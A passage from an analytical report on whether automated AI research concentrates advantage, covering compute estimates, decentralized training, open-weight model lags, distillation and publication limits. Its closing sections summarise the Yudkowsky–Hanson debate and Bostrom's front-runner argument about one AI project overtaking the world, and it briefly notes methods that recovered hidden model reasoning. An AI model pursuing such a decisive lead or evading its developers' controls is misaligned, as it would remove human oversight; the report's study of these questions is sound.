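For their second estimate, Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, because experiments must grow with frontier models to stay informative about them. They divided the company's research compute by the compute for its main training runs, then multiplied the result by a factor for how far researchers can extrapolate from small tests. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is good enough, the factor is 1,000. By this measure, experiments had become more expensive, because models grew faster than chips became cheaper. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model does not allow values below zero, but this one is statistically indistinguishable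 from zero, which would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

It is hard to choose between the two estimates. The first uses better data, but Whitfill and Wu point out that adding training compute to the calculation completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if the first were correctly specified. Both rest on 27 yearly observations of four companies. The weakest figure is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu set at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong".

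The contrast between the two estimates persisted under several variations, such as leaving out 2024 or using only DeepMind. But a different calculation of the price of compute lowered the first estimate to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements. The evidence that labour can easily replace compute is therefore weaker than the headline figure suggests.

For a group with little compute, the value of σ matters only if the group can get labour from somewhere other than its own chips. When each group gets all its labour from its own compute, ten times the compute gives ten times the output whatever σ is. But if a supplier rents agents so cheaply that both groups can have a hundred units of labour, the difference in output depends on σ. If the first estimate is right, the group with ten times the experiment compute produces only 1.3 times as much research. If the second is right, it produces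 ten times as much, because both groups have more labour than they can use.

The second estimate also implies that a group has to keep buying chips to run the same number of near-frontier experiments. Frontier training runs have recently grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). At that rate, a university whose compute stayed constant could run only a fifth as many of these experiments after one year, and a twenty-fifth as many after two.

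Better extrapolation from small models to large ones is the obvious remedy, and small groups are good at working on it. Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, has published formulas that predict the performance of models 300 times larger to within 0.2 per cent. This is encouraging, but predicting one recipe's performance at a larger size is easier than predicting which of fifty new ideas will still help at that size.

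### Limits on parallel research

In the worked example, more research always brought more progress, but with diminishing returns. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this is too generous, because it implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast at any given moment. Trammell's counterexample is a team trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements, usually over several rounds.

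Trammell therefore adds another input, "parallelization technology", meaning whatever lets a group divide research among many workers and combine the results. Anthropic's software for running teams of agents is one example. Useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology. When labour is scarce, as it has usually been, the limit set by the technology hardly matters, but it could matter a great deal once a company can run millions of agents.

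Two features of AI research impose such a ceiling. First, each step of a training run must wait for the one before. More chips allow more runs at once, but a three-month run still takes three months. Second, the agents must avoid repeating one another and learn from one another's results. Copies of one model may coordinate more easily than people do, since they can share code and logs without any onboarding, but they also tend to have the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

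Some evidence of such limits comes from AI research itself. *Does AI speed up research?* estimates that by March 2026 an agent could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of an expert's work, but that running it twice did not yield two weeks' worth. The article compares research to picking apples. The agent cheaply picks the ones within its reach, and a second agent of the same height finds them gone. OpenAI used some 10,000 agents for its proof about fluid flow, which shows that a hard problem can occupy a great many agents but not how long 1,000 would have taken.

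A limit on how many agents can usefully work on one problem constrains the largest group first. If the limit for a training method is 10,000, a company that can run a million agents gains nothing on that problem from the other 990,000, and a rival with 10,000 can match it. But the company can still use the rest on other problems, and it may keep its coordination software private, which would give it a higher limit than its rivals.

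Because copies of a model are similar, separate groups have an advantage over one large group if they think differently from one another. Ten laboratories that train their own models may try more varied ideas than a single company running ten times as many copies of its best model, but they will lose much of this advantage if they all rent Claude. Trammell also expects developers to learn to make their agents more diverse. Human researchers sometimes leave to start a competitor, as two of Anthropic's did with Mirendil, but Trammell observes that agents will presumably never be tempted to do so.

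Nobody has measured how many agents can work on a research problem before additional agents mostly repeat work. Trammell proposes testing this by giving increasingly large populations of agents the same problem for a fixed time. The test would help show how much of a frontier company's compute is an advantage and how much is surplus.

### How universities fell behind

Universities had too little compute long before agents could do research. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson documented the shift towards industry in *Science* in 2023, and summarised it in Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*. Companies built 11 per cent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 per cent in 2021. Across twenty standard tests, companies working alone or with a university had the leading model 26 per cent of the time in 2013 and 90 per cent by 2022.

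AI researchers moved to companies, where the computing power was. Companies hired about 21 per cent of new AI PhDs in 2004 and nearly 70 per cent in 2020, and their hiring of university AI faculty rose eightfold from 2006. Demand for GPUs on Canada's national computing platform for researchers grew 25-fold from 2013, and the platform could meet only a fifth of it. By 2021, companies' image recognition models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones. Google spent about $1.5 billion on DeepMind in 2019, as much as US federal agencies spent or planned to spend on AI in 2021.

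Thompson's explanation conflicts with Drexler's picture of loosely coupled tasks. In the drug industry, universities can identify new targets at a reasonable cost and leave the expensive clinical trials to companies. Thompson told Eastwood that AI is harder to divide this way because new functions for a system such as ChatGPT have to be built on the whole existing model. Agents have since made many AI research tasks easier to separate, but a university still needs a large model to study how one learns.

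Ahmed and colleagues' figures measure how much research has moved from universities to companies, but not how concentrated it is among those companies. Companies' 96 per cent share of the largest models would be the same whether two firms built them or fifty.

### Who has the compute now

At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of about 15.7 million Nvidia H100 GPUs, by Epoch AI's count of the main types. The largest single data centres, such as Anthropic's in New Carlisle, each had the equivalent of about 300,000, or less than 2 per cent of the total. A frontier company can use several data centres, however.

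Epoch AI's comparison with Bitcoin implies that a one-gigawatt AI data centre, which draws roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs about $30 billion. Chan and colleagues note that frontier companies are now investing more, as a share of the US economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme cost combined.

In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) observes that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each combine several of the necessary assets, such as cloud computing, models and access to users, while Nvidia holds a strategic position in advanced chips. Competing models may run on the same company's cloud. Marciniak describes a cycle in which compute leads to better models, which attract customers, whose money pays for more compute. Universities have no equivalent source of income.

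Marin shows how far an open project can get with help. In August 2026 it began training a model with 535 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens, and expected to finish the first phase on 1 December. Its team had grown to only ten full-time staff. Anyone can follow the run and read the code, data recipe and predictions made beforehand. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) says this scale "approaches the frontier" and is out of reach of most academic laboratories and even most companies.

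The model's total parameter count overstates how much computation it needs, because it is a mixture of experts and uses only 23 billion parameters for each token. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so the run needs about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI estimates that models of GPT-4's generation took around 2 × 10²⁵, eight times as many. Better methods make up for some of the difference. An earlier Marin mixture-of-experts model trained 3.6 times as fast in practice as the project's older design would have.

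Marin also depends on gifts. The foundation of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang and his wife provided the GPUs for this run, and Google donated the chips used for earlier models. Open Athena, a nonprofit, employs all the full-time engineers. Other large projects have used public machines. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes one such project, a model with about a trillion parameters. In each case, someone outside the project decides whether it can do another training run.

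### Training over ordinary internet connections

Several companies hope to do without donors or large data centres by pooling chips that belong to many people. The obstacle is slow communication between the chips. In ordinary training, many copies of the model each process different text, and after every step they average their changes to the parameters. Data centres have special high-speed links for this. Epoch AI calculates that for a model with 671 billion parameters, each exchange would take about eight days over a typical home connection, and the whole training run would take about 5,000 years.

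The main solution is to exchange data less often and send less each time. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the most convincing demonstration so far. Each participant holds a full copy of the model and trains it alone for 30 steps, which takes about 20 minutes. The participant's computer then calculates how much the parameters have changed, keeps only the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096, and rounds those to two bits. It stores what it left out and adds it to later rounds, so that small but persistent changes are eventually included. Every participant downloads the compressed changes, averages them and starts the next round from the same parameters.

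This shrinks the messages more than 146-fold. Exchanging them takes about 70 seconds, so the chips spend 94.5 per cent of their time computing. Participants can join and leave freely. Some might cheat, for example by copying others' work, so a checking program tests whether a contribution improves the model, and whether it helps more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text. Those who pass receive a reward.

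At least 70 participants contributed over the run, with an average of 17 per round. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, but did somewhat worse than Llama 2 on several tests of common sense. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the result shows that the method works but does not bring the participants near the frontier.

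It was also not open to everyone in practice, because each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* gives the price of eight as $50 an hour, which comes to $36,000 a month.

A second method suits cheaper hardware. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) cut a model of only 8.6 billion parameters into seven stages, so that each participant held one stage and passed compressed results to the next. The run used 330 machines, most with consumer GPUs, for 40 days. It reached 63 per cent of the efficiency of a data centre, even though machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. No participant held the complete model, which might let contributors own it jointly and charge for its use.

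Covenant-72B has the best claim to be the largest model fully trained on such networks, though other runs have used more parameters. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto (2026)*, a survey from June, names it as the largest its authors know of. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* describes a later run with 100 billion parameters, on 48 A100 GPUs in five American data centres, at about 65 per cent of the speed of centralised training. The run did not yet include open participation or mixed hardware. It also probably involved much less training than Covenant's, because 48 A100s would need well over a year to process as much text, even at their full rated speed. A framework from the company 0G handled 107 billion parameters in 2025, but 0G acknowledges that Covenant produced a working model that people can download.

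It is still far from the frontier. The figures in the first three rows below are calculated with the same rule of six operations per active parameter per token, and those in the last two are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Training run | Chips | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Agora's model (8.6 billion parameters) | Mostly consumer GPUs on the internet | 2.6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B | Participants' data-centre GPUs on the internet | 4.8 × 10²³ |
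| Marin (23 billion active parameters) | Donated GPUs | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Generation of GPT-4 | Company data centres | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Possible at a one-gigawatt site | One company data centre | 3 × 10²⁷ |

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest company runs. Covenant-72B falls within Epoch's range for internet runs, so it did little to close the gap. But since 2020 the compute used in internet runs has grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both rates continued, the two would meet in about five and a half years.

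Epoch AI infers that networks training AI models across many participants' computers could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, but it does not expect them to reach the frontier this decade. It bases this range on two precedents. At its peak, the volunteer project Folding@home had enough computing power to train a model of GPT-4's generation. The Bitcoin network represents enough investment for a frontier training run, but it pays its participants well. Adding participants also wastes some computing effort. Results from small networks suggest that one with 10,000 members might need six times as much compute as a data centre to produce an equally good model.

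One group can still control the research when many owners supply the chips. Covenant AI and its collaborators chose their model's design and the text it learned from, while participants supplied computing power in return for rewards. Many owners also contributed to Agora's run, but one group made the scientific decisions, and the company Pluralis operated the service that admitted new machines.

Scattered machines are better suited to running models than to training them. An earlier project, INTELLECT-2, used more than 800 machines to generate attempts at problems, and a smaller set of training machines used those attempts to improve a model of 32 billion parameters. The machines generating attempts supplied four times as much compute as the training machines, and they could work with a slightly outdated copy of the model, so slow connections mattered less. Research agents also spend their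 time on inference and mainly exchange text and code. Universities could therefore pool idle chips to run agents well before they could pool them to train a frontier model, as long as someone released an open-weight model good enough to do the research.

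## How methods and capabilities spread between groups

Pooled chips are useful for research only if somebody has released a good model to run on them. Small groups get many of their best tools from larger groups' releases. Knowledge also spreads through papers, code, people who change employers, and distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Sometimes a group learns only that a rival has succeeded at something and works out the method for itself.

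### Open-weight models

A company that publishes a model's weights (its parameters) gives others the finished capability all at once. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately, train it further or study its inner workings. Cursor built Composer on Kimi K2.5 this way. Others can also adapt a model to cheaper hardware. Soon after the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5 in February 2026, someone compressed it to run locally without an internet connection, according to Fast Company Middle East.

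A downloaded model's weights do not include the training data, the reinforcement learning tasks or the records of failed experiments. A group can therefore improve the model without knowing how to build its successor.

The best open-weight models also need a lot of hardware. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion parameters, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 has about three times as many. A model that runs on one consumer GPU has to be much smaller. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models of that size match the frontier within a year. A department without a cluster may therefore be up to a year behind unless it rents time from a company that hosts the larger models.

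Renting an open-weight model is often cheap. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute compared the open-weight GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 on cybersecurity tasks that both models solved every time. At the developers' list prices, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus cost $15.17.

Nobody can recall a model once people have copied its weights, so only action before release, usually by the developer, can block this channel. In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls ("A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking", Axios, 2026). Moonshot left material about cyberattacks out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent ("Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says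 it cut its hacking skills", The Next Web, October 2026). Alibaba released no weights for Qwen4-Max in November, although it has published many earlier Qwen models.

The US government had done little to restrict this channel by late summer 2026. The White House had a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but it reportedly did not cover open-source ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

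### How far behind open-weight models are

The lag is the calendar time between one group reaching a level of capability and another group reaching it. The capability gap is the difference between the two groups' capabilities at the same moment. Most estimates for open-weight models start with an index that combines many benchmark results into one score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. Its researchers tracked the best model of each kind over time, measured how much later open-weight models reached each score, and averaged the delays. They treated two models as level if the difference between their scores was not statistically significant. For example, they counted DeepSeek-V2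 as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126.

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had lagged behind the best closed models by an average of four months since January, using a somewhat different method. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. They tested this by recalculating the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. If the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the resamples, the closed model did not count as significantly better.

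That test is lenient because the scores are uncertain, so an open model can count as level with a closed model that has a higher best estimate. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025), and a lenient test could treat it as level with both. When Epoch AI required an open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

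The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind, because the earlier study averaged over levels of capability and the later one over days. Four months is also within the uncertainty range of the earlier estimate.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models as of 3 December 2026 using another index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best model on sale, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

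Kimi's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It has grown by a day every day since and will keep growing until a better open-weight model appears, so lags measured at release are shorter than averages over a whole period. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures lags at release and reports 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June 2026, down from a peak of almost ten months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024.

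Open models have been catching up when measured from that peak, but not from mid-2024. That summer, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 was level with the best closed model on Epoch AI's index for several weeks.

### Lag in cybersecurity

Governments have measured the lag between open-weight and closed models most closely in cybersecurity. AISI tested GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model it had examined, on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. One network takes 32 steps to break into, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the 32-step attack, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed closed ones by six to ten months.

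An agent doing AI research faces work more like the long attacks than the short tasks, because it must plan and recover from mistakes over many hours. The larger lag on long attacks may therefore be the better guide to the lag in research. However, AISI considers the long-attack results weaker evidence, because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That lag is longer than Epoch AI's figure of four months for general capability, but other tests found a shorter lag in cybersecurity than in general capability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated GLM-5.2 as similar in cybersecurity to a closed model from February 2026 and similar overall to one from December 2025.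 This evidence does not clearly show that hacking skills spread more slowly than other abilities.

| Source | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability, average since 2023 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 months (6 on a stricter test) |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 in cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 in cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
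| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro in general capability | About 3 months |

These lags are short given how little compute the trailing companies have. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The compute used in frontier training runs grows about fivefold a year, or tenfold in roughly 17 months. If capability depended on compute alone, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about 17 months behind. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Chinese companies must have made up much of the difference with better methods, whether they invented those methods or learned them from others.

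### Why private benchmarks show a larger lag

Anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark, so the questions can end up in a model's training data. A developer can also keep adjusting a model until it does well on that kind of question. Both are harder with a private benchmark, because its owner keeps the questions secret. In May 2026, open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on a selection of nine public benchmarks, and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones.

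The most likely explanation is that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to public tests. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* that one reason for this is that high scores help Z.ai raise money and directly affect its share price. But he thinks a mild form of this tuning is standard across the industry, and that Z.ai's published scores are genuine.

Private tests may also exaggerate the lag. Test owners often avoid sending secret questions to a Chinese developer, so they run its model through another hosting company, whose software may make the model perform slightly worse. Some private questions have also passed through the systems of companies that develop closed models, which could raise those companies' scores.

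One private benchmark, WeirdML, is especially relevant because it tests whether models can solve unusual machine-learning problems by writing code. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on it. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length, in September 2024. Eleven months later, no open-weight model had matched the o1 models on WeirdML. A university relying on the public indexes would have expected an open-weight research assistant of that quality much sooner.

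### What the published lags leave out

The indexes cover only models that outsiders can use. A closed developer usually has a model for some time before selling it, so it reached each level of capability earlier than the public record shows. The full lag between a closed developer and an open one is the published lag, plus the time the closed developer kept its model private, minus the time the open developer kept its own model private.

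Ergo's published lag of 177 days is measured from the release of Fable 5, but Anthropic's staff had access to an early version of Mythos fifteen weeks before that release. If that version was already as capable as Fable 5, Ergo was 282 days, or a little over nine months, behind Anthropic's own researchers on 3 December. Any time Amazon had already spent using Ergo internally would shorten that lag by the same amount.

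Lambert thinks Chinese models look so close to the frontier probably mostly because developers differ in how quickly they release models. Z.ai probably publishes a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. Chinese developers can use that time to improve their models, which then compete with American ones finished months earlier. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic very likely have far better models internally. A closed developer could therefore shorten the lag between its published models and its competitors' by testing its own for longer before release, even if no knowledge spread.

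### Papers and code

Other groups can learn a method from a paper, and if the code is published, they also have a working version of it. They can try a small change to a research tool the day it is published, but a change to the first phase of training has to wait for their next large training run.

In 2026 Moonshot published a technique of the second kind, called Attention Residuals. In an ordinary network, each layer adds its output to a running total, which the next layer receives. Attention Residuals instead lets a layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers. In the company's experiments, one version needed 20 per cent less training compute to match a standard model, and Moonshot then used the method in Kimi K3. A competitor about to start a training run could adopt the method at once, but if the run took three months, the resulting model would arrive at least three months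 after the paper.

Descriptions of open-weight model designs are plentiful. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) explains the designs of ten groups of open-weight models that came out in January and February 2026 alone. Developers can compare the designs, copy the parts they like and see which choices several teams have made independently.

Closed companies can use these papers without publishing their own work, so open publication helps trailing groups keep up with one another more than it helps them gain on the leader. A paper may also leave out the details that matter most at large scale, such as which data the developers discarded or how they fixed a failing training run.

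### People who change employer

Researchers who change employers bring knowledge that papers leave out. Someone who has watched several large training runs knows which ideas failed and which early signs of trouble to take seriously, and the new employer has access to that judgment from the first day.

Mirendil's founders came from Anthropic, but it is impossible to say how much their time there contributed to the startup's quick progress, since they also had ample money and good coding agents. Any attempt to measure how methods spread when people change jobs faces the same difficulty, because those people usually bring general skill along with particular secrets.

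Companies have only limited ways to stop departing researchers from taking what they know to a competitor. Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law bar them from taking documents or revealing specific methods, but they still remember which approaches failed. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, the law voids almost all agreements that forbid staff to join a competitor.

Hiring and acquisitions also concentrate researchers and engineers. For years, most new AI PhDs have gone to companies, and OpenAI bought Astral and brought the firm's staff into its Codex team. Z.ai, which grew out of a research group at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has a steadier supply of people. Lambert considers the university's large pool of able students central to the company's success.

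Automation could reduce how much knowledge spreads when researchers change jobs. When agents run the experiments, much of the knowledge of what failed is stored in logs and in the company's own models, so researchers who leave take less of it with them. If a company needs fewer researchers, fewer people can leave with what it has learned. But each of them would know about a larger share of the research, so a competitor could learn more from hiring one than it does today.

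### Distillation

A developer that distils a model sends it a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This works best if the answers include the original model's reasoning, because a worked solution to a mathematics problem gives the new model an example of every step and not only the final answer.

Collecting data from a competitor's model is cheap. A million worked solutions averaging 10,000 tokens each would cost $500,000 at $50 per million tokens. A company can start the day the model goes on sale, without the model's weights or anyone who worked on them.

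But distillation transfers only what a model's outputs show. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by giving GLM-5.2's base model much more post-training, with more reinforcement-learning exercises of more kinds. Lambert points out that a company cannot distil such exercises, the infrastructure to run them or the algorithms that combine them. It may be able to buy some of the exercises, because American firms that make them increasingly sell to Chinese developers too. Lambert concludes that distillation is not the major reason Chinese companies keep up.

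Gradient Flow is more pessimistic about their position, listing over-reliance on distillation among several weaknesses that limit how capable Chinese models can become. The two views are partly compatible. A model that learns only from a teacher's answers has no obvious way to surpass the teacher, so a company that depended on distillation would stay close behind the leader without passing it. GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 on some benchmarks, which suggests that Z.ai did not rely on distillation alone.

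American companies have responded with bans in their terms of use and account closures. They also hide most of a model's reasoning, so customers see only a summary or the answer. Google has long complained about attempts to extract its models' reasoning with large numbers of prompts. These defences have only partly worked. Lambert cites a recent paper in which simple methods recovered hidden reasoning from frontier models, and he asks why American companies were seeking the government's help instead of fixing the flaw.

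Withholding a model altogether prevents distillation more reliably. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic limited to selected partners in April 2026, could build complete cyberattacks by itself. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. Anthropic has an interest in showing that open-weight models are dangerous, but CAISI separately studied GLM-5.3's hacking skills and ranked it first among open-weight models.

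Z.ai thus needed about five months to produce a model with similar skills. It would have had trouble distilling those skills from Anthropic's models, because even the public Fable 5 passed risky cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. The restrictions may have delayed Z.ai, but they did not keep the capability within one company for half a year.

### Knowing that something is possible

News that a competitor has solved a problem is useful even without the solution. A research group normally has to decide how long to keep trying something that may not work. Once it knows a solution exists, a fourth attempt after three failures looks much more worthwhile.

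OpenAI showed with o1-preview that reinforcement learning could teach a model to reason at length. It did not publish the training method and hid the model's full reasoning from customers. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, the first highly capable open-weight reasoning model, with a paper describing its training method. By the following summer, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai had roughly caught up with DeepSeek. OpenAI's secrecy had delayed competitors by a few months, although their models' weaker results on WeirdML show that they had not recovered everything OpenAI withheld.

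In October 2026 two companies almost simultaneously solved the same famous problem, which concerned a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has *n* variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The question is whether any choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying all the choices takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, so each extra variable doubles the work. Faster methods were known, but their running time still grew exponentially. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, this was unavoidable, because for some constant *c* above zero, every method needs at least about 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case.

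On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof by its AI that refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Anthropic then posted its own refutation, "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (October 2026), in which the exponent of the running time grows more slowly than *n*. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Within days, outside researchers had posted simpler proofs, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026).

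Claude found its algorithm ten days before OpenAI's announcement, so the published proof cannot have been its source. Somebody at one company may still have heard what the other was working on. The simplest explanation is that both companies had models capable of solving the problem and tried it at about the same time. Keeping a result secret offers little protection in such a case, because a competitor can find it independently.

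Publication gave the outside researchers a complete proof to study, and simplifying a proof is much easier than finding one. They contributed within the week without needing a frontier company's private model, though commercially available models may have helped some of them.

Discoveries about how to train large models will probably spread less easily than proofs, because a group needs a computing cluster to confirm them. A second frontier company can rediscover a training method about as easily as it can rediscover a proof, but a university may have the same idea and never learn that it works.

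### Limits on publication

Frontier companies already publish selectively, as Anthropic did when it cut evidence from METR's assessment. OpenAI and Anthropic went further in early December 2026, when they announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their techniques ("Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography", December 2026).

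The companies did this for security reasons rather than competitive ones. They say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, and that they have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. Even so, every other group with a strong model can learn from their statement that such weaknesses exist. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser warned in "In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less" (December 2026) that no one can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

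It is too early to say how long this secret will last. If DeepSeek's response to o1 is a guide, a well-equipped competitor might need a few months to work it out. A university could need much longer, since it has neither the unreleased models that made the discovery nor the compute for a comparable search. Limits on publication therefore widen the gap between frontier companies and everyone else more than the gaps among frontier companies.

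### China's draft export controls

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the Chinese government has more power over this channel than any other government. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. "Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry" (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces.

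China's draft export rules exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, so groups abroad could keep using Kimi K2.5 or GLM-5.3. New open-source exports of the listed technologies would need a licence, available through a simplified procedure. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to "MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI" (ChinaTalk, October 2026).

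The proposal had not visibly slowed releases by early December. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 19 days after the draft appeared. A licence that officials grant within days would make little difference to groups abroad. But the government could also use the procedure to delay or refuse a particular model, and a developer that expected this might sell access through its website instead, which the draft does not cover.

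Raschka's figures give a rough idea of what other countries would lose if China stopped releasing new models. On 3 December the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind the best closed models, and the best American one was 177 days behind. Without Kimi K3.1 Pro and other Chinese models, the open-weight lag would therefore have been almost twice as long. It might then have grown further, because American developers also learn from Chinese models and papers, or it might have shrunk if companies such as Amazon had seen an opportunity to replace the Chinese models.

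## Whether faster research widens the leader's advantage

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight models were three to six months behind the best closed ones, depending on whether one counts Chinese models. Drexler warned that private tools could open wide gaps between groups if they sped up research enough. Whether that happens depends on how much the other groups also speed up and how quickly they learn from the leader.

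### Yudkowsky and Hanson

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated whether a single AI project could overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, because an AI system that improves its own design also gets better at improving it. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, where the chain reaction died away until physicists had added enough uranium, then grew by itself. If AI has a similar threshold, a project that crosses it slightly before its rivals could be far ahead by the time they cross it. Yudkowsky also doubted that projects would gain much from one another's work, because an improvement to one design might not fit another.

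In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identified the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much a system gains when it uses its intelligence to become more intelligent.

Hanson replied that progress usually comes from many small innovations, which spread as people copy them, sell them or change jobs. A project that makes one useful innovation in a hundred gets most of its progress from the other ninety-nine, so it can't leave everyone else behind by relying on its own work. Bergal (2019), who interviewed Hanson for the research group AI Impacts, describes his main interest as "lumpiness", or whether AI advances through a few big improvements or many small ones. Hanson told her that human-level AI was a century or more away, which now looks much too long, but the argument about lumpiness doesn't depend on that estimate.

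AI research since then has produced both small and large innovations. Karpathy's agent cut a model's training time by 11 per cent through 20 small changes, which is the pattern Hanson expected. OpenAI's discovery that models could learn to reason at length was a much larger innovation, yet DeepSeek had a comparable open-weight model four months later. A large innovation gives its owner a lasting lead only if it is also hard to copy.

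### Bostrom on the front-runner

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered this question in *Superintelligence* (2014) by comparing how long the transition to superintelligent AI would last with how much time would separate the leading projects when it began.

If the transition takes days or weeks, the front-runner will probably finish before anyone else has started. If it takes decades, several projects will go through it together, and none will be overwhelmingly ahead at any point. A transition of months or a few years could have either outcome. In past technological races, rivals were usually months or years apart. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and the United States launched a satellite about four months after the Soviet Union.

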